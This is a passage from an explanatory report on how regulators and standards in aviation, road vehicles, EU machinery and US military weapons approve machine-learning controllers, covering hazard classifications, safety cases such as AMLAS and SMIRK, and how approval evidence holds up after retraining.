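Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because engineers cannot point to the unneeded parts of a network. Paul and colleagues therefore argue for it indirectly, using a safety assessment that lists every way the network could contribute to an accident, including wrong answers on normal images. A requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output must then address each one. If the list is complete, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect.

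The weak point is the condition that the list of failures is complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove for a system working in the real world. Their own list is explicitly incomplete because it is only an illustration.

The requirement for handling wrong answers is also weak. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. If glare or darkness leads two networks to the same wrong answer, the system need not announce a failure, and the experiments on redundant networks suggest that such shared errors are common. The delay also matters, because ten cycles would last one second at ten cycles a second but ten seconds at one image a second, the rate at which the training images were recorded. In the version without a pilot, an announcement alone would not keep the aircraft on the runway. Paul and colleagues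 present the redundancy as a simple example and say that others are possible, so these objections concern the example more than the method.

The study does not resolve how to measure a network's probability of failure or how to test whether data represent complex conditions, both of which are necessary for level A. The three properties give engineers a clear list of claims to support, but the evidence must still come from tests, proofs and monitors, which have the same limits here as elsewhere.

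### Progress towards the first approvals

The learned components closest to civil approval advise pilots rather than control the aircraft. Daedalean's traffic detector uses a neural network to find aircraft, helicopters and birds in camera images and alerts the pilot of a small aircraft. The company applied for approval in December 2021 and hoped for level C approval in 2023. It planned a level B visual landing guidance system for 2024, which would control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing.

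The expected approval dates slipped. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the traffic detector was expected in early 2025. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA's framework would permit a first approval of an assistance system in 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first use would probably be runway overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection.

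None of these reports records a completed approval. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) described aircrew assistance as a use the industry was exploring and named no approved airborne system.

Advisory functions are a sensible place to start because a pilot can look out of the window and ignore a false traffic alert. Approving one would test the data and model checks of learning assurance on a real product. It would set little precedent for a learned controller that moves the elevators, because the pilot may have only seconds to notice a wrong command. The learned software that flew the X-62A sets no civil precedent either, because it flew a military test aircraft with safety pilots on board.

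## Approval in road vehicles, industrial machinery and weapons

An airliner cannot carry passengers until an aviation authority has approved its design. Other machines follow looser rules. Car makers in the United States and makers of most industrial machinery in Europe certify their own products, and governments approve the weapons of their own armed forces. These rules are one reason learned controllers reached the road and the battlefield before they reached the airliner cockpit.

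### The car industry's standards

ISO 26262 is voluntary, though car makers commonly write it into contracts with their suppliers. It grades each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (probably fatal). Exposure runs from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (situations that arise on almost every trip). Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% can. The integrity level follows from the sum:

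S + E + C = 7 → ASIL A,  8 → B,  9 → C,  10 → D

Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

A fault that stops an assistance system from braking for a stationary car could cause a fatal crash (S3), and drivers meet stationary traffic on almost every trip (E4). If the maker assumes that 99% of drivers will brake in time (C1), the sum is 8 and the function needs ASIL B. In Volvo's test-track experiment, however, only 72% of the supervising drivers avoided the object. At that rate the hazard is C3, the sum is 10 and the function needs ASIL D. The maker's assumption about drivers would therefore lower the required ASIL by two levels, much as Boeing's assumption about pilots kept the rating of MCAS low.

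At ASIL D, an assessor from outside the development department has to review the result, but the assessor may work for the same company.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard on intended functionality, give engineers little help in specifying or checking a training set. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is meant to fill that gap. It covers the random hardware faults, systematic errors and inadequate outputs through which a learned component can contribute to danger on the road.

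A team that applied it to a learned pedestrian detector would begin by turning the goal of braking for pedestrians into measurable properties, such as the miss rate within 50 metres at dusk. It would then write requirements for the data, including which people must appear in the images, the lighting and the accuracy of the labels. The team would specify, collect, check and maintain the data sets as it would any other safety-related part of the car. If the detector failed in tests, the team would look for the cause in the data, the model or the training. Finally, it would set out the evidence as a structured argument and plan how to monitor the detector in service.

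The steps in ISO/PAS 8800 resemble EASA's learning assurance, but no authority has to agree to the outcome. ISO/PAS 8800 also sets no acceptable miss rate, so two companies could both follow it and release detectors of very different quality.

### Self-certification in the United States

US law requires manufacturers to certify that each new vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA writes these standards but does not approve vehicles before they go on sale. Most of the standards describe a physical property, such as the strength of a seat belt, or a test. None covers how well software drives overall. A company can therefore sell a car with a learned controller without first showing the federal government the controller's training set, safety case or test results.

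NHTSA can regulate a learned function by its results. Its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, as issued, requires new cars to pass track tests with vehicles and pedestrian dummies, including some tests in the dark. The tests work equally well for hand-written and learned software because they measure only whether the car stops. But they cover only a few prescribed scenes, and a detector could pass them all and still fail to detect a person pushing a bicycle. The rule therefore sets a minimum and gives little evidence of how the system performs in other situations.

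States decide whether driverless services may operate on their streets. California requires permits, which allowed it to stop Cruise in 2023. NHTSA's strongest power is to investigate defects and force recalls once vehicles are on the road. It also collects the crash reports that most outside analysis of driverless cars depends on.

Supporters of self-certification can point out that it lets companies improve their software quickly and that recalls and lawsuits punish bad products. But these penalties come after the unsafe behavior. Waymo, for example, recalled its software only after its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

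### Type approval and the United Nations rules

In Europe, a national authority, such as the RDW in the Netherlands, has to approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. The authority usually relies on tests and document checks by a specialised technical service. Other EU countries then have to accept the approval. A 2022 EU regulation opened this route to fully driverless vehicles, at first in small series. EU law also lets a national authority provisionally approve technology that existing rules do not cover, and other countries can choose whether to accept that approval. That would explain why Tesla Assisted Driving has spread through the EU one country at a time.

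Track tests can easily measure braking distance, but they cannot cover everything an automated driver might meet. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted global rules for automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require the manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and to have a company-wide safety management system. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules arrived a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving failed to come true.

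The forum adopted two parallel documents because countries approve cars in different ways.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Main users | Countries with type approval, such as those of the EU and Japan | Also countries with self-certification, such as the US |
| How it takes effect | Six months after the UN notifies the member countries, unless more than a fifth object | Through each country's own rulemaking |
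| Who judges the safety case | The approval authority | Whoever the country's law appoints |

Regulation 185 therefore cannot take effect before early 2027. It covers vehicles from light quadricycles to cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The Global Technical Regulation has no effect on American roads until the US government acts. The law firm Sidley (2026) explained before the vote that each country would implement it through its domestic process.

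GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main requirements of the Global Technical Regulation: a safety management system, a safety case, validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and monitoring and reporting after release. The three forms of testing cover one another's gaps. Simulation can cover thousands of dangerous encounters, track tests check whether the simulator reproduces the real car, and road tests expose the car to situations nobody thought to simulate. None of the requirements depends on how the engineers produced the software, so neural networks need no separate chapter in the rules.

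This generality is also a weakness, because the rules do not specify what miss rate is tolerable for a pedestrian detector or how many simulated miles are enough. In May 2026 the drafting group's list of further work still included mutual recognition, system updates and the practical side of in-service monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Mutual recognition will be harder than for brakes, because two authorities may reach opposite conclusions from the same safety case but will get nearly the same number when they measure the same stopping distance. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

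Regulation 185 covers only systems that perform the whole driving task, so it does not apply to a Tesla whose driver has to supervise. It therefore does not protect the drivers with the hardest job, who must watch a machine that seldom fails.

### IEC 61508 and the place of a learned part

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions in any industry. The car industry based ISO 26262 on it, and IEC 62061 adapts it to machinery. An emergency stop, a guard that cuts the power when someone opens it and a light curtain that halts a robot when a hand breaks the beam are all safety functions, and each gets a safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that operate continuously, the levels correspond to these limits on dangerous failures:

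| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed by the 3/p rule |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A fleet of 1,000 identical machines would accumulate the hours needed for SIL 2 in about four months of continuous running, and for SIL 3 in about three and a half years. Statistical evidence is therefore much easier to get for these machines than for an airliner's worst failures, provided they all run the same frozen model in similar factories. But engineers calculate failure rates mainly for random hardware faults. For systematic faults, IEC 61508 instead lists development techniques, which become stricter at higher levels.

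The standard does not ban artificial intelligence, although one entry in those lists has led people to think it does. The 2010 edition marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards and gives no recommendation at SIL 1. The entry concerns software that uses AI to correct faults while the machine is running, not a neural network trained in advance to recognise a hand. Engineers may also use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it. The larger obstacle to using learned software is that the rest of the standard assumes readable code, with requirements traced to it and tests that cover it.

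ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and IEC published in 2024, sorts learned components by what they do. These are four of its usage levels, with examples from a factory cell in which a robot arm works near people:

| Usage level | Role of the learned part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within the safety function | A network finds people in camera images and stops the arm |
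| A2 | Works inside the safety system but does not decide | A network reports that the camera lens is getting dirty |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A network moves the arm, and a conventional light curtain stops it |
| D | Has no influence on the safety function | A network checks finished parts for scratches |

Two further levels, B1 and B2, cover AI that engineers use only as a tool during development.

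Level C is the obvious choice for a learned controller, since the safety function stays conventional. The controller still matters, because it determines how often the safety function has to act. Suppose, for illustration, that the light curtain fails to stop the arm once in 10,000 demands. If the old controller moved the arm towards a person's hand once a month, an injury would occur about once every 830 years. If the learned controller does so ten times a day, the interval falls to less than three years, even though the curtain is just as reliable. Engineers who move a learned controller to level C therefore have to measure its demand rate, and measure it again after retraining.

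ISO/IEC TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Class I covers components that engineers can develop and review under existing standards. Class II covers components for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that achieve the required properties. Class III covers components for which engineers cannot identify such methods. A tiny network might qualify for Class I if a computer can check every possible input. A network that processes camera images could be in Class II if its makers can support it with tests, data checks and a monitor. The boundary between Class II and Class III is hard to draw and depends on judgement.

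A technical report cannot impose requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it would give assessors requirements to check a product against.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

EU law determines who must confirm that a machine is safe. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the risks, keeps the technical file and applies the CE mark without a third-party assessment. The regulation lists six categories of product that a third party must assess. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, one for safety components sold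 separately and the other for machines with such functions built in.

In these cases a notified body, an independent company or institute that a government has authorised for the task, has to examine the product or the maker's quality system. For machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy, the regulation makes three specific demands:

1. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
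2. The machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
3. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

A runtime monitor is well suited to the first demand, because a few position sensors and some ordinary code can keep an arm inside a fixed space whatever the network commands. The record would help investigators, who can't trace a failure of the network to a faulty line of code.

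The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a frozen model. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training and remains hard to predict afterwards. The regulation's preamble gives this reading some support, since it lists opacity and dependence on data among the reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network has both. However, "evolving" normally describes something that still changes. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the machine's intended evolution after sale, which makes little sense for a model that will not change. Excluding frozen models therefore fits the wording better, although including them fits the regulation's purpose. Until the Commission or a court decides, a manufacturer would be wise to involve a notified body.

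Even under the narrower reading, some frozen models would still need outside assessment. Devices that detect people are on a second list, for which manufacturers may assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. As long as no such standard covers learned detection, the maker of a frozen person detector needs a notified body.

### How the 2026 amendments divide machinery between two laws

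The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI that would have applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. Products in Section A have to meet the Act's requirements directly. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, which already included cars and aircraft, but sector-specific laws have to incorporate its requirements.

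The amended texts divide the questions as follows:

| Question | Law that answers it |
|---|---|
| Is the AI system high-risk? | AI Act, Article 6(1) |
| What must the manufacturer show? | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, with additions from the Commission |
| Who assesses the product? | Machinery Regulation |
| Under what rules may companies test it in real conditions before sale? | AI Act, Article 60a |
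| When do the new AI requirements apply? | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

The Commission has to write the additions as delegated acts, which the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block. The additions must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the change should spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act.

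The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without the additions for a little over 18 months, from 20 January 2027 until August 2028. During that time, a notified body could check that a self-evolving safety component stays within its movement space, but the law might not set detailed requirements for the component's training data.

The division is also partly circular. Under Article 6(1), an AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. Whether the law requires this depends on the Machinery Regulation, and partly on its undefined term "self-evolving". If a frozen model falls outside that term and no other rule requires a notified body, the model is not high-risk, and the Commission's new requirements will not cover it.

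In the factory cell, the network that finds people and stops the arm performs a safety function. The network that moves the arm does not, but under the amended AI Act it also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. Even then, it is high-risk only if the machine needs outside assessment for a reason related to health or safety. Leaving it out of the high-risk category is reasonable while a conventional light curtain guards the cell, but would be much less so for a mobile robot that moves freely among people.

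### MIL-STD-882E and the rigour of weapons software

The AI Act excludes systems that are only for military use, so neither of these EU laws governs a learned weapon. The United States has published more of its rules than most countries. MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, grades software by combining the severity of a possible accident with the software's degree of control over the hardware. Severity ranges from negligible to catastrophic, which includes any death. The degree of control ranges from none to autonomous, which means that nobody and nothing can intervene in time.

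A learned controller might steer a drone for the last 500 metres without a radio link. An error could kill friendly soldiers, so the severity is catastrophic. Nobody can correct the course, so the control category is autonomous. Together, these ratings give the software a criticality index of 1, the most demanding of five. The developer must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.

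The last analysis on this list, that of the code, cannot be completed in a meaningful way for a neural network, because the network's behaviour lies in its weights. MIL-STD-882E does not forbid the weapon for that reason. If the developer leaves a task required for software criticality index 1 incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and a named senior official must decide whether to accept that risk and take responsibility for the decision. This is more honest than inventing a failure rate, but accepting the risk does not make the weapon safer.

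A designer can change the control category to semi-autonomous by adding an independent device that detects a wrong course and disarms the warhead in time, but the index for a catastrophic accident stays at 1. The index falls to 2, which no longer requires code analysis, if a separate controller or person has to complete each command and independent safeguards cover each hazard. This reduction is justified only if the safeguard works. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the launch, but nearly all their information came from the system they were supposed to check, so an approval button alone would be a poor reason to skip the analysis.

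### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

MIL-STD-882E deals with accidents in all kinds of equipment. A separate Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, covers weapons that choose their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a decision flowchart and a new working group, but set no major new limits on development.

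The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that the relevant judgement comes before launch, when someone authorises the use of force, and that even many conventional weapons allow no continuous supervision afterwards. This argument is sound for a missile whose behaviour the commander knows. With a learned weapon, the commander can judge a launch only if tests have shown how the weapon behaves in the surroundings where it will be used.

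Developers must verify the weapon's hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges from the whole system. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, which must show the weapon's status.

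The Russian drone that struck an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia illustrates what the limit on time and area could achieve. Under such a rule, a drone without a radio link would have to break off once it left its permitted area, because it could not contact an operator. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce this boundary if the drone knows its position, but that code cannot determine whether an object inside the boundary is a propane tank.

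Senior Pentagon officials must review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the weapons enter service. The directive exempts some categories, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, generally need no such review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the military fields some weapons capable of acting autonomously as semi-autonomous, solely by restricting how crews may use them. A change of orders could then allow crews to use an unreviewed function without any change to the software.

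The 2023 text may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear from public accounts whether the Pentagon has since issued it. The memorandum also orders a yearly review. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

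### Military guidance on testing AI

The Pentagon has also published guidance on how to test learned systems. A manual of December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which military users try out equipment in realistic conditions. A guidebook of February 2025 covers earlier tests during development, including separate tests of the data and the trained model as well as tests of the complete weapon. Much of this would be familiar to an aviation engineer. The greatest difference is that an enemy deliberately looks for inputs on which the network fails. Pai's formula for the error rate depends on how often each input occurs in use, and an enemy can make those inputs occur more often.

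NSPM-11 calls for AI systems to be robust, which it defines as performing well in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers can check some conditions beyond the stated limits, but no test programme can cover them all. The memorandum also directs officials to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation by early October 2026. The White House did not say how much of those methods it would make public.

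GAO surveyed one official from each of ten military AI projects about how the projects were dealing with safety guidelines, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's 2021 principles, which call for verification and real-time monitoring. However, four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use, which is not necessarily a bad sign, since a team that looks for hazards should find some.

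The survey covers ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem, because guidance has little effect without enough people to apply it and check its use. The office that helps to teach the guidelines had permission to employ ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing lost about half its staff in a reorganisation in 2025.

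### Limits, independent checks and public evidence

| | Upper limit on what a learned part may do | Independent check before use | Evidence open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in the US | None in federal law | None at federal level; some states require permits | Crash and recall reports; safety evidence only if the company publishes it |
| Driverless vehicles under UN Regulation 185 | None | Approval authority | The rules, but generally not the safety case |
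| Machinery in the EU | No general limit; a self-evolving machine must stay within its task and movement space | Notified body for self-evolving safety functions and some other products | Generally none; authorities can demand the technical file |
| Weapons in the US | None by type of weapon | Senior review and operational testing, both inside the Pentagon | Policies and some audits, but few test results |

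Only aviation has proposed a cap on learned software based on the harm a failure could do. The draft of ED-324 sets that cap at level C. Elsewhere, a manufacturer may propose a learned part for any function if it can support the claim that the part is safe or, for a US car, if it accepts responsibility for the result. War on the Rocks confirms that Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

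If regulators had applied aviation's cap to cars, Waymo could not have run its service or collected the record that shows fewer injuries. But without a cap, safety depends on the quality of the evidence and on someone competent to reject it if it is weak. In the United States, no federal agency checks cars in advance, but outsiders can count the crashes afterwards. In a factory, a fence or a light curtain can often contain the harm from a bad controller, and a notified body examines cases where the learned part is itself the safeguard.

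Weapons have the weakest safeguards of the three. Their designers cannot fence them off in use, the reviewers belong to the same department as the buyers, and secrecy keeps outsiders from repeating the analysis. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found the Pentagon unwilling to discuss its reviews under Directive 3000.09. Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy could use a published list of a network's errors to deceive it, but outside examiners with security clearances should still review these weapons.

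Congress could fill part of this role. A Senate committee completed a draft defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would require appropriate levels of human judgement by law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The draft does not specify what human judgement involves, so the reporting duty may be more useful. It would give people outside the Pentagon test results to question before the next version of a weapon enters service.

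## Retraining after approval and the safety case

An approval covers one version of a learned controller. Retraining can change every weight, so engineers have to decide how much of the old evidence still holds. A safety case, which consists of a written argument and its evidence, makes this easier by recording which claim each test, proof and analysis supports. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) limits a safety case to a given application in a given environment. The argument forms a tree, with the claim that the machine is safe enough at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence at the end of every branch.

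### A safety case for a learned brake

Borg and colleagues published a full safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, their simulated pedestrian brake. A much shortened version for the whole brake could look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The brake is safe enough on rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h | The brake has two hazards, and it must also work as a whole | Claims 1.1 to 1.3 |
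| 1.1 It rarely misses a pedestrian | A missed pedestrian is the first hazard | Misses in 3.2% of test images within 50 metres (limit 7%) |
| 1.2 It rarely brakes for nothing | Ghost braking is the second hazard | 0.015 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres (limit 0.1) |
| 1.3 The whole car reacts in time | A correct detection can come too late | Braked in all 25 simulated encounters and avoided a collision in 23 |

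The argument in a safety case can fail even if every measurement is right. In the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. The engineers must either argue that no brake could have prevented them or exclude such encounters from claim 1.

The tree also shows where one claim depends on another. SMIRK's detector alone produced too many false detections, so the group added an anomaly detector that rejects images unlike the training data. This brought false detections within the limit, but the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927 out of 92,592. Anyone who adjusts the anomaly detector to improve claim 1.2 therefore has to check claim 1.1 again.

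### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Each of its six stages ends with a piece of the argument.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the machine's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, taking into account backups and human supervision. AMLAS assumes that the machine's own requirements are correct, so the safety case for the whole machine has to show this separately.

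2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these requirements into properties of the model that they can measure. "Identify pedestrians" might become a rule that the box the model draws around a person is at most 10% too large in any dimension.

3. **Data management.** They specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a recogniser of 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. Engineers have to find the combinations with no images and explain why the gaps are acceptable.

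4. **Model learning.** Developers train several candidates, record their decisions and choose one. The choice involves trade-offs, for instance between missed pedestrians and false alarms.

5. **Verification.** A separate team tries to make the model fail, using data that the developers have never seen. It can also use mathematical proof.

6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the machine, test the combination and plan for wrong outputs. If a pedestrian vanishes from the detector's output for a few images, for example, the car can assume that she is still there.

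In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the sixth stage for every update. The method takes a lot of work even for a simple function. Borg and colleagues had to produce 34 pieces of evidence and argument for a braking system that deals with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. AMLAS also leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer can complete every stage with limits that are too loose.

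### The reinforcement-learning version

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error. The biggest change is in stage 3. Because there is no fixed data set, engineers write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, and apply the four data properties to the simulator. In stage 4 they record the reward function, and in stage 6 they log sequences of actions, because a single action may look harmless.

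Their example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The reward function favours getting closer to the destination and is meant to penalise collisions and time in the zones. The verification team tested random starting positions, as the developers had, and also started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

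| Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random missions | Verifiers, 500 random missions | Verifiers, 250 missions starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the destination in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3. The result supports AMLAS's requirement that a separate team look for difficult cases.

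However, even the general tests prove less than the table suggests. The missions averaged 15.5 steps, but some could have taken 20 or more. A success rate of 60.8% in 500 missions has a 95% interval of about 56% to 65%, so the true rate could be below the limit. The published formulas also contain two errors. One formula confuses the label for a collision with the label for reaching the destination. The reward function subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle, although the low collision rate suggests that the program used the correct sign. An assessor who checks only that each claim has a supporting document would miss both errors.

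### UL 4600

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a complete autonomous vehicle or similar product. Koopman, one of the plaintiffs' experts in the Toyota case, led the work on its first draft. The standard lists topics the safety case must cover, from unusual road users to maintenance mistakes, and requires an independent assessment. It does not set a crash rate or prescribe a particular technique.

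The lists in UL 4600 make it harder to forget a hazard, and they work for both learned and hand-written software. As with any list, though, a manufacturer can address every item with a poor argument, so the standard depends heavily on the assessor's competence and willingness to reject a case.

### Confirmation bias

In 2011 Leveson argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She preferred analyses that try to show how the system could be unsafe.

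The best-known evidence of bias in safety cases is the loss of an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. They left more than 40% of the hazards open. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues also found faulty reasoning in published safety arguments. These are individual cases, and controlled experiments are scarce, so nobody can say how much more bias a safety case causes than another form of report would.

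SMIRK shows how a favourable summary can hide a weak spot. In test images where the pedestrian was partly hidden, the complete system missed 226 of 1,031 people (22%). Borg and colleagues published this figure but still concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, because the 7% limit applies to the average over all images. This does not prove bias, but a sceptical assessor would have asked for a separate limit for partly hidden pedestrians.

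One remedy is to attach to each claim the reasons it might be false, called defeaters. For claim 1.1, a defeater could be that the test images came from the same simulator as the training images. The claim stands only once engineers have answered the defeater or openly accepted it. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases, written by people who know the aircraft. Both ideas are sensible, but there is even less evidence that they reduce bias than there is of the problem itself. Publishing the argument also helps, since outsiders could find the weakness in SMIRK only because Borg and colleagues released the detailed results.

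### Which evidence survives retraining

| Evidence for the old version | Value after retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards and requirements | Still valid if the machine's use has not changed |
| Test images and scenarios | Reusable, but engineers need new results |
| Proofs about the network | Invalid until a tool has checked the new weights |
| Proofs about a separate monitor and backup | Valid if the new controller cannot bypass or mislead them |
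| Operating hours | Evidence about the developer's methods, but not direct evidence about the new weights |

The most cautious policy is to repeat all testing and verification after each retraining. This is reasonable for tests and proofs that run automatically, but infeasible for road miles, because a company that released a new version every month would have to drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles every month.

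Regression testing is a less demanding option. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of scenarios and compare the results one by one, because totals can hide new failures. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 80. Retraining may have corrected 50 failures and introduced 30, and engineers need to explain those 30 before release. A fixed set can also miss rare errors. A random set of 1,000 scenarios, for example, has about a 90% chance of missing an error that affects 1 in 10,000 situations. If developers keep retraining until the new version passes, they gradually fit it to the test, so part of the set should stay hidden from them. Engineers should also add scenarios after every accident and near miss.

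Engineers can also run the new version silently beside the old one, as in the shadow operations that EASA would allow. For inputs with one correct answer, the comparison gives a useful limit:

Pr(new version wrong) ≤ Pr(old version wrong) + Pr(versions disagree)

The new version can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where the two disagree. A computer can find disagreements without knowing the correct answers, so people need to inspect only the inputs on which the versions disagree. By the 3/p rule, 3 million independent inputs without a disagreement would show, with 95% confidence, that the versions disagree on fewer than one in a million. This method reduces labelling but not operating time, because very rare disagreements take as long to appear as very rare failures. Releasing the new version gradually, starting with 1% of the fleet, can expose problems that arise only when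 it is in control, while limiting the harm.

Engineers can also bound the change mathematically. In the miniature pedestrian detector used earlier to explain repairs, they raised one weight from 2 to 2.2 and the other from 1 to 1.15. These are increases of 10% and 15%, so every object's score rises by between 10% and 15%. The detector reports a pedestrian at a score of 10, so it will still report every object that previously scored at least 10 and none that previously scored below 10/1.15 ≈ 8.7. Engineers can keep the old results for both groups and retest only objects with old scores between 8.7 and 10.

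In 2020 Brandon Paulsen and colleagues introduced a tool that calculates such bounds for real networks. It compares two networks of the same structure and calculates a limit on how far their outputs can differ. If an old braking network always applies at least 60% of full force in some region, and the new one never differs from it by more than 5 percentage points there, the new one always applies at least 55% in that region. The method works best for small networks and small changes, such as rounding the weights. After a full retraining, the weights may differ so much that the bound is useless.

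### Permitted changes agreed in advance

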